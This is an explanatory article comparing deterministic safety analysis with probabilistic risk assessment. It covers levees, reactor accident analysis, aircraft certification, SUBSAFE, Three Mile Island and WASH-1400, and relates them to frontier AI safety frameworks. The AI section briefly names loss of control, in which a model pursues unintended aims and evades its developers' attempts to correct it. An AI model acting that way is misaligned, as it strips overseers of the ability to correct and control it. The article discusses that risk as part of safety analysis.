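# Deterministic and probabilistic safety philosophies applied to frontier AI

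## Two ways of showing that a dangerous technology is safe enough

Engineers mainly use two methods, deterministic safety analysis and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), to show that a dangerous technology is safe enough to use. In a deterministic analysis, they choose a list of severe events, make pessimistic assumptions about each one, and show that the system withstands them all, without calculating how likely each is. In a PRA, they list the chains of failures that could lead to harm, estimate how often each would occur and how much damage it would do, and compare the total risk with a limit. Nuclear regulators rely on both methods.

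Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a version of the same problem. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protection once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Engineers developed neither method with these models in mind.

### What risk means

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that analysts still use. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible course of events then becomes a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of them:

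R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Without the probabilities, the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) of scenarios and consequences describes the hazard. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth because the ship is a safeguard. Deterministic analysis works mostly with pairs. The engineer picks scenarios and checks their consequences, and likelihood affects only which scenarios are picked.

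People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick rejected this definition because it treats very different risks as equal. For example, a certainty of losing one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both come to one expected death. They preferred to keep every scenario, with its probability pᵢ and damage xᵢ. An analyst ranks the scenarios from mildest to worst and adds each one's probability to those of all the worse scenarios, so that Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N. Plotting Pᵢ against xᵢ gives a risk curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

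One objection to any such list is that it can never be complete. Critics of an early reactor study said they worried less about the accidents its analysts had found than about those they had missed. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category called "other" with its own probability. Analysts would set that probability from the available evidence, which always includes the fact that no such accident has happened yet. This was possible because Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a degree of belief and reserved the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. They saw probability as the tool for reasoning with scarce data, so a lack of data was no reason to avoid it. The early history of reactor safety, however, gives grounds for doubting whether numbers reached this way deserve any trust.

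### One flood wall, two verdicts

The two methods can disagree about levees, the raised banks that keep rivers out of towns. For decades the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sized levees by a fixed rule. According to the National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000), the Corps usually started from the "100-year flood", the flood that a river has a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding in any given year. It then added 3 feet of height, called freeboard, to allow for waves, floating debris and errors in the forecast water level. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the same rule to certify levees, and certification freed people living behind them from compulsory flood insurance.

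This is a simple deterministic rule, with one design event, one fixed allowance and a pass-or-fail result. The event has a probability attached, but officials chose that probability with little analysis. Gilbert White, a geographer who took part in the choice, later recalled that they needed some figure to start with and that 1 percent seemed moderately reasonable.

In the 1990s the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers tried a probabilistic rule for levees. Its engineers quantified the uncertainty in how often large floods occur and in how high the water stands at a given flow. They then added up the chance of overflow across floods of every size, from the 10-year flood to far rarer ones. A levee passed if the expected chance of flooding was below 1 percent a year.

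The table compares the rules in two towns, using figures from the National Research Council's *Levee Certification* (2000). Its first three rows give the height each rule required, in feet above the estimated level of the 100-year flood.

| | East Peoria, Illinois | West Sacramento, California |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Yearly chance of flooding below 1% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Mixed rule of 1997 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
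| Chance that a levee with 3 feet of freeboard holds the 100-year flood | 45.3% | 99.9% |

A levee in East Peoria with exactly 3 feet of freeboard meets the fixed rule but narrowly fails the probabilistic one. A levee in West Sacramento with 1 foot of freeboard easily meets the probabilistic rule but falls 2 feet short of the fixed one. Rivers differ, so 3 feet may be far too little in a narrow channel where the water level varies a good deal, and much more than enough in a broad basin that spills into storage areas. A fixed allowance therefore provides very different amounts of safety in different places, and a town cannot tell from the rule alone how much it has.

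The probabilistic rule did not last either. FEMA concluded from a dozen Corps projects that the rule led to levees with only 0.1 to 1.5 feet of freeboard, which had only a 50 to 75 percent chance of holding the 100-year flood. The two agencies withdrew the rule after three years. The National Research Council committee attributed much of the trouble to engineers testing only the mean of their estimates of the yearly chance of flooding against the 1 percent limit, which left the uncertainty in those estimates out of the decision. The committee also blamed the Corps's inexperience with the method.

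In 1997 the Army Corps of Engineers adopted a rule that combined the two approaches. It kept the 100-year flood as the design event but required a levee to have at least a 90 percent chance of containing it. If the old standard of 3 feet of freeboard gave a chance between 90 and 95 percent, that standard still applied. If it gave more than 95 percent, a town could build a lower levee that gave 95 percent. Under this rule East Peoria needed a much higher levee and West Sacramento a slightly lower one.

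A single safety standard can combine the two approaches, as one did in the Netherlands after the North Sea flood of 1953. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, a national commission calculated that the sea at Hoek van Holland would have risen to 5 metres above the national reference level that night if every contributing factor had been at its worst. It had reached 3.85 metres. Based on flood records, the yearly chance of a 5-metre level was about 1 in 10,000. In setting the standard, the commission also compared the cost of stronger defences with the losses they would prevent.

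A dike can also fail before water passes over its top, for instance if its foundation gives way. Dutch authorities long judged their dikes by the chance that the sea or river would exceed a certain level, and the government began the Floris Project in 2001 partly to assess other ways the dikes could fail. The American committee had found a similar gap in the Corps's calculations. Choosing between a fixed allowance and a probability would not have closed the gap, because nobody had listed the missing scenarios.

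### From trials on paper to mixed practice

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with far less experience. In 1947 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a committee under the physicist Edward Teller to review the safety of new reactors. The committee could not rely on the usual method of trial and error. "The trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic," Teller said, according to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator. The committee told each designer to imagine the worst plausible mishap, soon known as the "maximum credible accident", and to show that the design could prevent it or limit its effects. North Carolina State College followed this procedure for the first civilian reactor, which began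 operating in September 1953. The college chose a type of reactor whose physics strongly limited any runaway chain reaction.

Calling an accident "credible" was implicitly a judgement about its likelihood. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), designers chose which accidents to plan for by the rough order of magnitude of their frequency, which they estimated from general industrial experience. The accidents they left out could be very severe. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) describes a 1957 government study which estimated that a reactor accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. The AEC asked experts how likely such an accident was and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but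 admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

Attempts in the mid-1960s to better estimate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. One contractor, working from scant operating data, could only conclude that one was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgement, put the yearly probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the commission published none of this work. Kaplan and Garrick's advice, given some fifteen years later, has the same weakness, because analysts with little evidence can still produce a probability, and it could be almost any number.

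The deterministic approach also had problems. Until 1966 engineers had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactive material even in the worst accident. That year reviewers recognised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that from then on the industry could no longer claim that a disaster was impossible and had to argue that it was very unlikely. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer, who found the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary, proposed judging reactors by the probability and consequences of each accident across a whole spectrum. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full assessment of this kind.

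Regulators have kept both methods. The newest American licensing route for reactors, Part 53, is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements* for this route, an applicant must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or some other systematic evaluation of risk, and use the results to help choose which events the design has to handle. The applicant must then analyse the design-basis accidents by deterministic methods, rely only on equipment and human actions that the rules recognise as safety-related, and show conservatively that the plant stays within its limits. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting the owners of existing plants use PRA results to decide which changes need its prior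 approval. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission intends this to supplement the deterministic licensing basis.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against events that society will not accept with probabilistic assessment of everything else. They argue that AI developers should do the same.

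### Frontier AI models and safety frameworks

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. A foundation model is an AI model that can serve many purposes, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for foundation models so capable that they could have dangerous abilities. The term usually implies the most advanced models of the day.

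Developers do not write a model's internal logic by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Touzet and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to deterministic guarantees for AI, because engineers have no blueprint from which to work out the system's behaviour. The probabilistic method is also difficult to apply, because AI has only a short record of accidents from which to estimate frequencies.

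A safety framework is a developer's published policy for dealing with severe harm from its models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In outline, the developer chooses which dangerous capabilities to track, sets thresholds for them, tests its models against those thresholds, and ties each threshold to safeguards such as access limits, monitoring or tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up).

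The frameworks cover different harms, but four kinds recur. A model might help people make biological or chemical weapons they could not have made alone. It might find and exploit software flaws, making cyberattacks easier or carrying them out itself. It might automate AI research, so that new models are developed faster than anyone can check them. Or its developers might lose control of it if it pursued aims they did not intend and evaded their attempts to correct it. Developers treat loss of control less uniformly than the other three.

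A capability is a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. The harm it causes also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what barriers they face. Touzet and colleagues therefore argue that a model's score on a capability test is an input to a risk estimate, not a substitute for one. However, reactor designers who plan for a maximum credible accident do not estimate its probability either, and reactor regulation has been based on planning for such accidents since it began.

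Hatz's review of 43 works covers nuclear weapons and treaties as well as power plants. The usual objection in those works to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts and because learning why a nuclear practice would fail for AI is itself a finding. A comparison of safety methods has to meet the objection in detail, by showing which of the two philosophies AI developers' safety frameworks follow and what each philosophy misses when the system is a general-purpose model.

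## How design-basis analysis works

Design-basis analysis, the form of deterministic safety analysis used in nuclear power, follows a fixed sequence of steps. The design passes if every outcome engineers calculate stays within its limits.

### The steps

Engineers begin by listing initiating events, the faults that could set off an accident, such as a pipe breaking or a pump stopping. For the large water-cooled reactors now running in the United States, they traditionally take the list from chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use to review a plant's safety report. The NRC's guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* helps designers of other kinds of reactor build their own list.

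Engineers then group the events by their effect on the reactor, such as removing too little heat or draining its water. They also separate events expected during a plant's life from rarer accidents. A common disturbance, such as a turbine shutting down, must leave the fuel undamaged. A rare accident may damage some fuel, as long as water can still cool the core and the radiation dose outside the plant stays within limits. Within each group, engineers look for the case that comes closest to a limit and use their analysis of it to represent the whole group.

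Next, engineers apply the single-failure criterion, which requires the safety systems to do their job even if any one component in them fails, on top of the event that started the accident. Failures that follow from one fault count as a single failure, so if an emergency generator does not start, the loss of all the pumps it powers is part of the same failure. Engineers check the possible single failures and assume the one with the worst outcome. Designers therefore have to install at least two sets of pumps and power supplies, because one set must be enough if the other fails.

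Engineers also assume pessimistic starting conditions, with the reactor running slightly above its licensed power and its hottest fuel as hot as the operating rules allow. They generally count only on "safety-related" equipment, which is built and tested to the strictest standards, even if other pumps on the site would probably help. They then calculate the course of the accident and compare the results with fixed limits called acceptance criteria.

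### A large pipe break

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, pumps push hot water past thousands of fuel rods at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Each rod consists of uranium pellets inside a thin zirconium-alloy tube, called cladding, which keeps the radioactive material out of the water.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines the accident to analyse as one in which water escapes through a broken pipe faster than the normal supply can replace it. The break can be any size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water pouring out of both ends. Engineers must analyse enough breaks of different sizes and locations to be sure they have included the most severe.

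For the additional failure, engineers usually assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity supply and that one of its two emergency generators does not start, which leaves half the pumps working. But at some plants the outcome is worse if only one injection pump fails, because all the sprays that cool the containment building then work, which lowers the pressure in the building and slows the return of water to the core. Engineers therefore have to calculate the effects of several failures to find the worst one.

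Appendix K, a set of rules, gives pessimistic values for the calculation. Analysts normally assume the reactor was at 102 percent of its licensed power. They also assume the fuel's radioactive decay produces 20 percent more heat than a 1971 industry standard predicted. Since 1988, plant owners have been able to use realistic calculations instead and allow for the uncertainty in the result.

When the pipe breaks, most of the water escapes as steam within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops because it needs the water, but radioactive decay still produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full power, or roughly 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and the cladding heats up quickly. As the pressure falls, tanks of pressurised water empty into the reactor automatically. Analysts assume that the water from the tank connected to the broken pipe runs out through the break. The surviving pumps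 then refill the reactor from the bottom, and the rising water cools the rods over the next few minutes.

The main danger is that very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen, and turns the metal into a brittle oxide that may shatter when cold water reaches it. The regulation sets five acceptance criteria:

| What engineers calculate | Limit | Danger |
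|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | The reaction with steam speeds up and the cladding turns brittle |
| Oxidation of the cladding at its worst point | 17% of its thickness | The cladding shatters |
| Hydrogen from the cladding | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | The hydrogen burns or explodes |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it | Damaged rods block the flow |
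| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low for as long as the fuel gives off significant heat | The core heats up again later |

The 2007 edition of the safety report for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona gave a highest cladding temperature of 2,110 °F, 90 degrees below the limit. The break that came closest to the oxidation limit was modelled at 80 percent of the flow from a complete rupture, and was not the largest one.

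After the calculation passes, an owner who finds an error in it that changes the highest temperature by more than 50 °F must report the error to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The sizes of smaller errors are added together regardless of direction, so one that raises the temperature by 30 degrees and another that lowers it by 30 count as 60. If a corrected result exceeds a limit, the owner must propose immediate steps to put the plant back within the rules.

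### What a pass proves

Passing the analysis shows that the cladding will stay below 2,200 °F if the pipe breaks and one other component fails, provided the computer model is right. The regulator does not learn from this how often such a break will happen, or what would happen if two other components failed. A plant whose cladding reaches 1,600 °F and one whose cladding reaches 2,110 °F both get the same passing result.

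The proof also depends on the limits being right. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, used an interim temperature limit of 2,300 °F from 1971 and adopted the present limits at the end of 1973 after a long public hearing. In 2014 the NRC proposed revising them because research had found new ways in which cladding becomes brittle in this kind of accident (*Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, 2014). For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen over years in a reactor and can then turn brittle before 17 percent of it has oxidised. NRC staff sent the commissioners a final version of the revision in March 2016 (McCree, *Draft Final Rule*, 2016), but the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old limits in July 2026.

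Here the safety margin, the distance between the limit and the point of failure, turned out to be smaller than engineers had thought. The plants and their calculations had not changed, and every plant that had met the limit still did.

Others have challenged the limits on different grounds. Mark Edward Leyse, a member of the public, argued that experiments on bundles of damaged fuel rods cast doubt on parts of the criteria and the approved calculations. The NRC rejected his two petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. Another petition, described in the Federal Register (2025), asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. Plant owners would instead have to show that no more than 10 percent of fuel rods would rupture after a large break, and no more than 1 percent after a small one.

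### Who writes the list

The method depends heavily on which events are chosen, yet American rules have never set out how to choose them. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC acknowledges that current regulations use the term "design basis events" to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, without defining the term there or giving criteria for selecting the events. In practice, NRC staff listed the events in their review manual. Plant owners analyse those events with methods that the staff accept, and the staff review the results.

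The list has had serious gaps. After operating experience and risk studies drew attention to two kinds of accident that were not on it, the NRC wrote separate rules for them. The first is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity and its emergency generators. In the second, something disturbs the reactor and the control rods fail to shut it down. Both involve more failures than the single-failure criterion requires engineers to assume, so a plant could meet the criterion and still be vulnerable to them.

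Under the July 2026 proposal, the regulations would define both design-basis events and beyond-design-basis events, and draft guidance would classify events mainly by how often the initiating event occurs. The NRC considered using the frequency of the whole accident sequence instead, but decided against it because applicants would then typically need a full risk assessment or something similar. Events that occur often enough would still go through a deterministic analysis, but frequency estimates would determine which events those are.

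For reactors not cooled by ordinary water, the NRC endorsed a method in 2020 that classifies whole event sequences by how often they are expected to occur. Sequences expected more than once in 100 years of a plant's operation count as ordinary occurrences. Those expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years form the design basis, and rarer ones fall outside it.

The proposal could also shorten the list. Owners who adopted the new definitions could leave out events they had shown not to be credible, unless another regulation specifically covers them. Applicants would no longer have to analyse the sudden ejection of a control rod and could propose a different accident in its place. POWER reports that they could also propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits, and that the NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According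 to PolicyRisk's *NRC Downgrades Some Nuke Leaks to 'Worse Than Planned' Status* (2025), draft NRC guidance from November 2025 would treat even the pipe break as beyond the design basis at certain locations.

National practices differ too. The conclusions in the IAEA's *International Conference on Topical Issues in Nuclear Installation Safety* (2014), the proceedings of a meeting held two years after the Fukushima accident, call for more consistent use of design-basis definitions between countries and for guidance on when designers should assume multiple failures.

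### An engine failure at the worst moment

Aircraft certification uses the same reasoning. A twin-engine airliner must be able to lose one engine during take-off and still climb away. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1. Up to that speed the pilots can still stop on the runway, and beyond it they must continue. The rules assume that the engine whose loss does the most harm fails just before V1, so that the pilots notice the failure when it is barely possible to stop.

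From that point the aircraft must reach a height of 35 feet within the take-off distance. Once its wheels are up, a two-engined aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4 percent, or 24 metres up for every 1,000 metres forward, and a four-engined aircraft at 3 percent. When an airline checks whether a departure will clear nearby hills and buildings, it subtracts 0.8 percentage points from the gradient a two-engined aircraft can achieve. If the aircraft could not clear them at that reduced gradient, as can happen on a hot day or from a high airport, the airline has to reduce the load.

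Engine failures are now very rare, but the requirement does not depend on how rare they are. Aircraft manufacturers can cut an engine's power in a test flight and measure the climb. Reactor designers cannot test a break in the main pipe of a full-size power reactor, so they rely on computer models that they check against smaller experiments.

Civil aircraft also have to meet a single-failure rule, which requires that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Aviation regulators combine this rule with limits on how often failures may occur. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical systems, write that engineers have been very good at showing that aircraft systems meet their requirements. They attribute all the failures of modern aircraft to requirements that did not deal with every hazard.

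Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its MCAS software could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the software as less than catastrophic, so the single-failure rule did not prevent the design. Bloomfield and Rushby give no count of accidents to support their broader claim, but the nuclear list has the same weakness they describe, because engineers can apply a single-failure rule only to dangers that somebody has recognised and rated correctly.

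### Submarines and verifiable evidence

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme applies a strict deterministic standard to how submarines are built and maintained. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a seawater pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks did not work well enough to bring the submarine to the surface. During the Thresher's last overhaul, inspectors had tested some of its pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard, but they never tested most of the others.

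SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep seawater out and those that let the crew recover from flooding. Before the Navy certifies a submarine, each of these parts needs what the programme calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts from measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. A test record for a weld counts, but an estimate that the weld is very unlikely to fail does not, however good the statistics behind it, because nobody can check the estimate against the weld itself. If evidence is missing, it has to be produced, for instance by testing the part again, or an authorised official has to approve the exception.

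Touzet and colleagues count submarine operations among the industries that use both methods, but SUBSAFE certification does not use probability. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. The record is impressive, although submarine design, training and rescue equipment also improved over the same period. The programme works partly because its scope is narrow enough that the Navy could name the event it feared and list the parts that mattered.

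### Strengths, and the objection from Three Mile Island

Under deterministic rules, a designer knows in advance what to show, and a reviewer can check it by repeating the calculation or watching a pump start. The rules also work when nobody knows how likely an accident is. A complete rupture of the largest pipe has never happened in a commercial water-cooled reactor, so any estimate of its frequency has to come from indirect evidence. Plants have emergency pumps for that accident anyway, and the pumps can also help in accidents outside the design basis.

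Critics of the method usually cite the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed in their pipes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

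The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But one instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, and the operators, who had been trained not to overfill it, cut the flow. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted, even though no large pipe had broken. About 45 percent of the zirconium in the core reacted with steam, compared with the 1 percent allowed for cladding in the design-basis calculation.

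A presidential commission led by John Kemeny argued that regulators and the industry had concentrated on large breaks and neglected smaller failures. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to respond, while a small leak develops over hours and its outcome depends on what people do. The commission also criticised the single-failure criterion because it did not require licence applicants to analyse accidents with two independent failures, such as the one at Three Mile Island.

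The regulation already required owners to analyse breaks of different sizes, including small leaks. But engineers grouped these with larger breaks, assuming that a plant able to survive the worst break could also survive the milder ones. The pumps could have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running, but nobody had analysed what operators would do during a slow leak with misleading instruments. There had been a warning in 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut the emergency water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the core was unharmed.

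Engineers can always add to the list, but in this case it took an accident to prompt changes. The NRC then made plant owners analyse small leaks again and rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to the temperatures and pressures they saw without first working out which accident was under way. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had already found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break did.

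## How probabilistic risk assessment works

In a PRA, analysts use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees, to find possible chains of failure and estimate how often each would happen.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts begin with an initiating event and draw an event tree that forks at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. To find how often a sequence would occur, analysts multiply the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each success or failure along the path.

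Analysts need to know how likely each safety system is to fail. Whole systems rarely fail, so there are few failures to count, and analysts draw a fault tree for each system instead. They start from the system's failure and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach events whose rates they can estimate, such as a pump not starting or an operator forgetting a step.

An "and" gate in a fault tree joins causes that must all occur to produce an event, and an "or" gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves side by side. Both have to close to stop the flow, so they belong under an "and" gate. If the valves were one behind the other in a single pipe, either could stop the flow, so they would belong under an "or" gate. Analysts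 multiply the probabilities of independent causes at an "and" gate. At an "or" gate they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when all of them are small.

The trees simplify a real plant. A valve in a fault tree either works or fails, but a real valve can leak. Fires fit even less well, as Lewis and colleagues point out, because they vary in severity and duration. A complete tree for a reactor could have billions of paths, so analysts must choose which to follow.

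A nuclear assessment has three levels. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. At Level 2, they work out how often the containment building would then fail and how much radioactive material would escape. At Level 3, they add weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and contaminated land.

### A worked example

A hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once in 1,000 years. It has two emergency cooling trains, each a complete set of pump, pipes, valves and power supply, and either one can keep the core cool.

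A fault tree gives the chance that one train fails. Workers take the train out of service for an hour of testing each week, which makes it unavailable 0.6 percent of the time. The pump fails to start 0.3 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent of the time someone has left a valve closed. Any one of these disables the train, so the analyst adds the three probabilities and gets 1 percent.

The chance that both trains fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent and no single cause, such as a shared power supply, can disable both. If the containment building fails in 1 out of 10 cases of core damage, the event tree gives:

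Core damage: 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ a year

Release: 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ a year

| Path through the tree | Yearly frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least one train works | About 1 in 1,000 | Core undamaged |
| Both trains fail, containment holds | 9 in 100 million | Core damaged, little escapes |
| Both trains fail, containment fails | 1 in 100 million | Large release |

This plant would pass a design-basis analysis because one train is enough if the other fails. It would still pass if each train failed 1 time in 10, but the PRA's estimate of core damage frequency would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000 a year.

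The same arithmetic can show how much an actual fault matters, a use mentioned in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Suppose an inspector finds that one train in the example has been broken for a month. With only one working train, the frequency of core damage from this sequence was 1 in 100,000 a year, so that month added about as much risk from the sequence as eight normal years.

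Errors in the inputs can grow in the same way. If each train really fails 3 times in 100 rather than once, both fail nine times as often as the analyst calculated. Analysts therefore give each input a range and carry the ranges through the trees, so the result is also a range. A real assessment repeats this for dozens of initiating events and adds up the frequencies of thousands of sequences.

### The Reactor Safety Study

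Engineers tried probabilistic risk assessment long before they could make it work. According to *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site proposed in 1953 to examine each link in the chains of small malfunctions and mistakes that might lead to a reactor disaster, and then combine the results. The company gave up on realistic figures within eight months. Its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. The fault tree came to the nuclear industry in the 1960s from aerospace, where engineers had used it on the Minuteman missile.

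In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from American reactors. The project involved sixty people, took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

The team analysed two plants, one of each main American type, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. A typical fault tree contained about 300 basic causes, which could combine in some 30,000 ways to make the system fail. The team calculated the harm to the public for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and number of people exposed.

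Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. The team concluded that a melt would most likely cause less than one death, because the containment would hold for some time and the ground beneath the plant would trap most of the molten material's radioactivity. Many engineers had assumed that a melted core would always bring disaster. The team put the chance of an accident that soon killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

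Rasmussen's team found that human error, along with small leaks and ordinary disturbances, contributed much of the risk. The team estimated that in some circumstances an operator would fail to open a manual valve 1 time in 100, while the valve itself would be stuck closed 1 time in 10,000 and would have ruptured 1 time in a million. Earlier analysts had often left out human error and the time equipment spends out of service for testing or repair, and some had calculated that a system would fail only once in 100 million or a billion attempts. Rasmussen's team included these causes and found that most of the safety systems in the pressurised-water plant would fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 10,000.

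The study's Executive Summary, which far more people read than the main report, compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in the United States. But the reactor figure counted only people who died soon after the accident. Another table in the summary shows that an accident with a 1-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would also cause about 170 cancer deaths a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all.

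### The Lewis review

After two years of argument over the study, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group, which included past critics and defenders of the study, reported in September 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more, but that Rasmussen's team had applied them badly in several ways.

Lewis and colleagues mainly criticized the study's treatment of uncertainty. The team had said its probabilities could be five times too high or too low, which put the chance of a core melt roughly between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues were certain that this range was too narrow, but they could not say by how much. They also could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate,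 but it had probably underestimated the risk from single causes that disable several systems, which lowered it.

One calculation shows how much could depend on a statistical assumption. To find the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor, the team made two extreme guesses. If the rods failed independently, and each failed 1 time in 10,000, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If instead one rod's failure meant that all three failed in 1 percent of cases, the figure was one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team assumed that the truth followed a particular bell-shaped curve centred midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and took the midpoint:

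√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary bell curve would have put the midpoint at the simple average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They thought the team should have given upper and lower limits where there was this little data, and carried them through to the final result.

Lewis and colleagues also objected to generalizing from two plants to 100. One of the two had a device that automatically switched off certain pumps, which cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors did not have it in 1975. The reviewers found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly.

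In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the commission also said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable.

The industry disputed part of the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have underestimated it by more than a factor of 4. The company had reason to defend the study, having worked on it as a contractor, but still found its error range 13 times too small. Critics and defenders disagreed about the direction of the error, but both thought the study had claimed too much precision.

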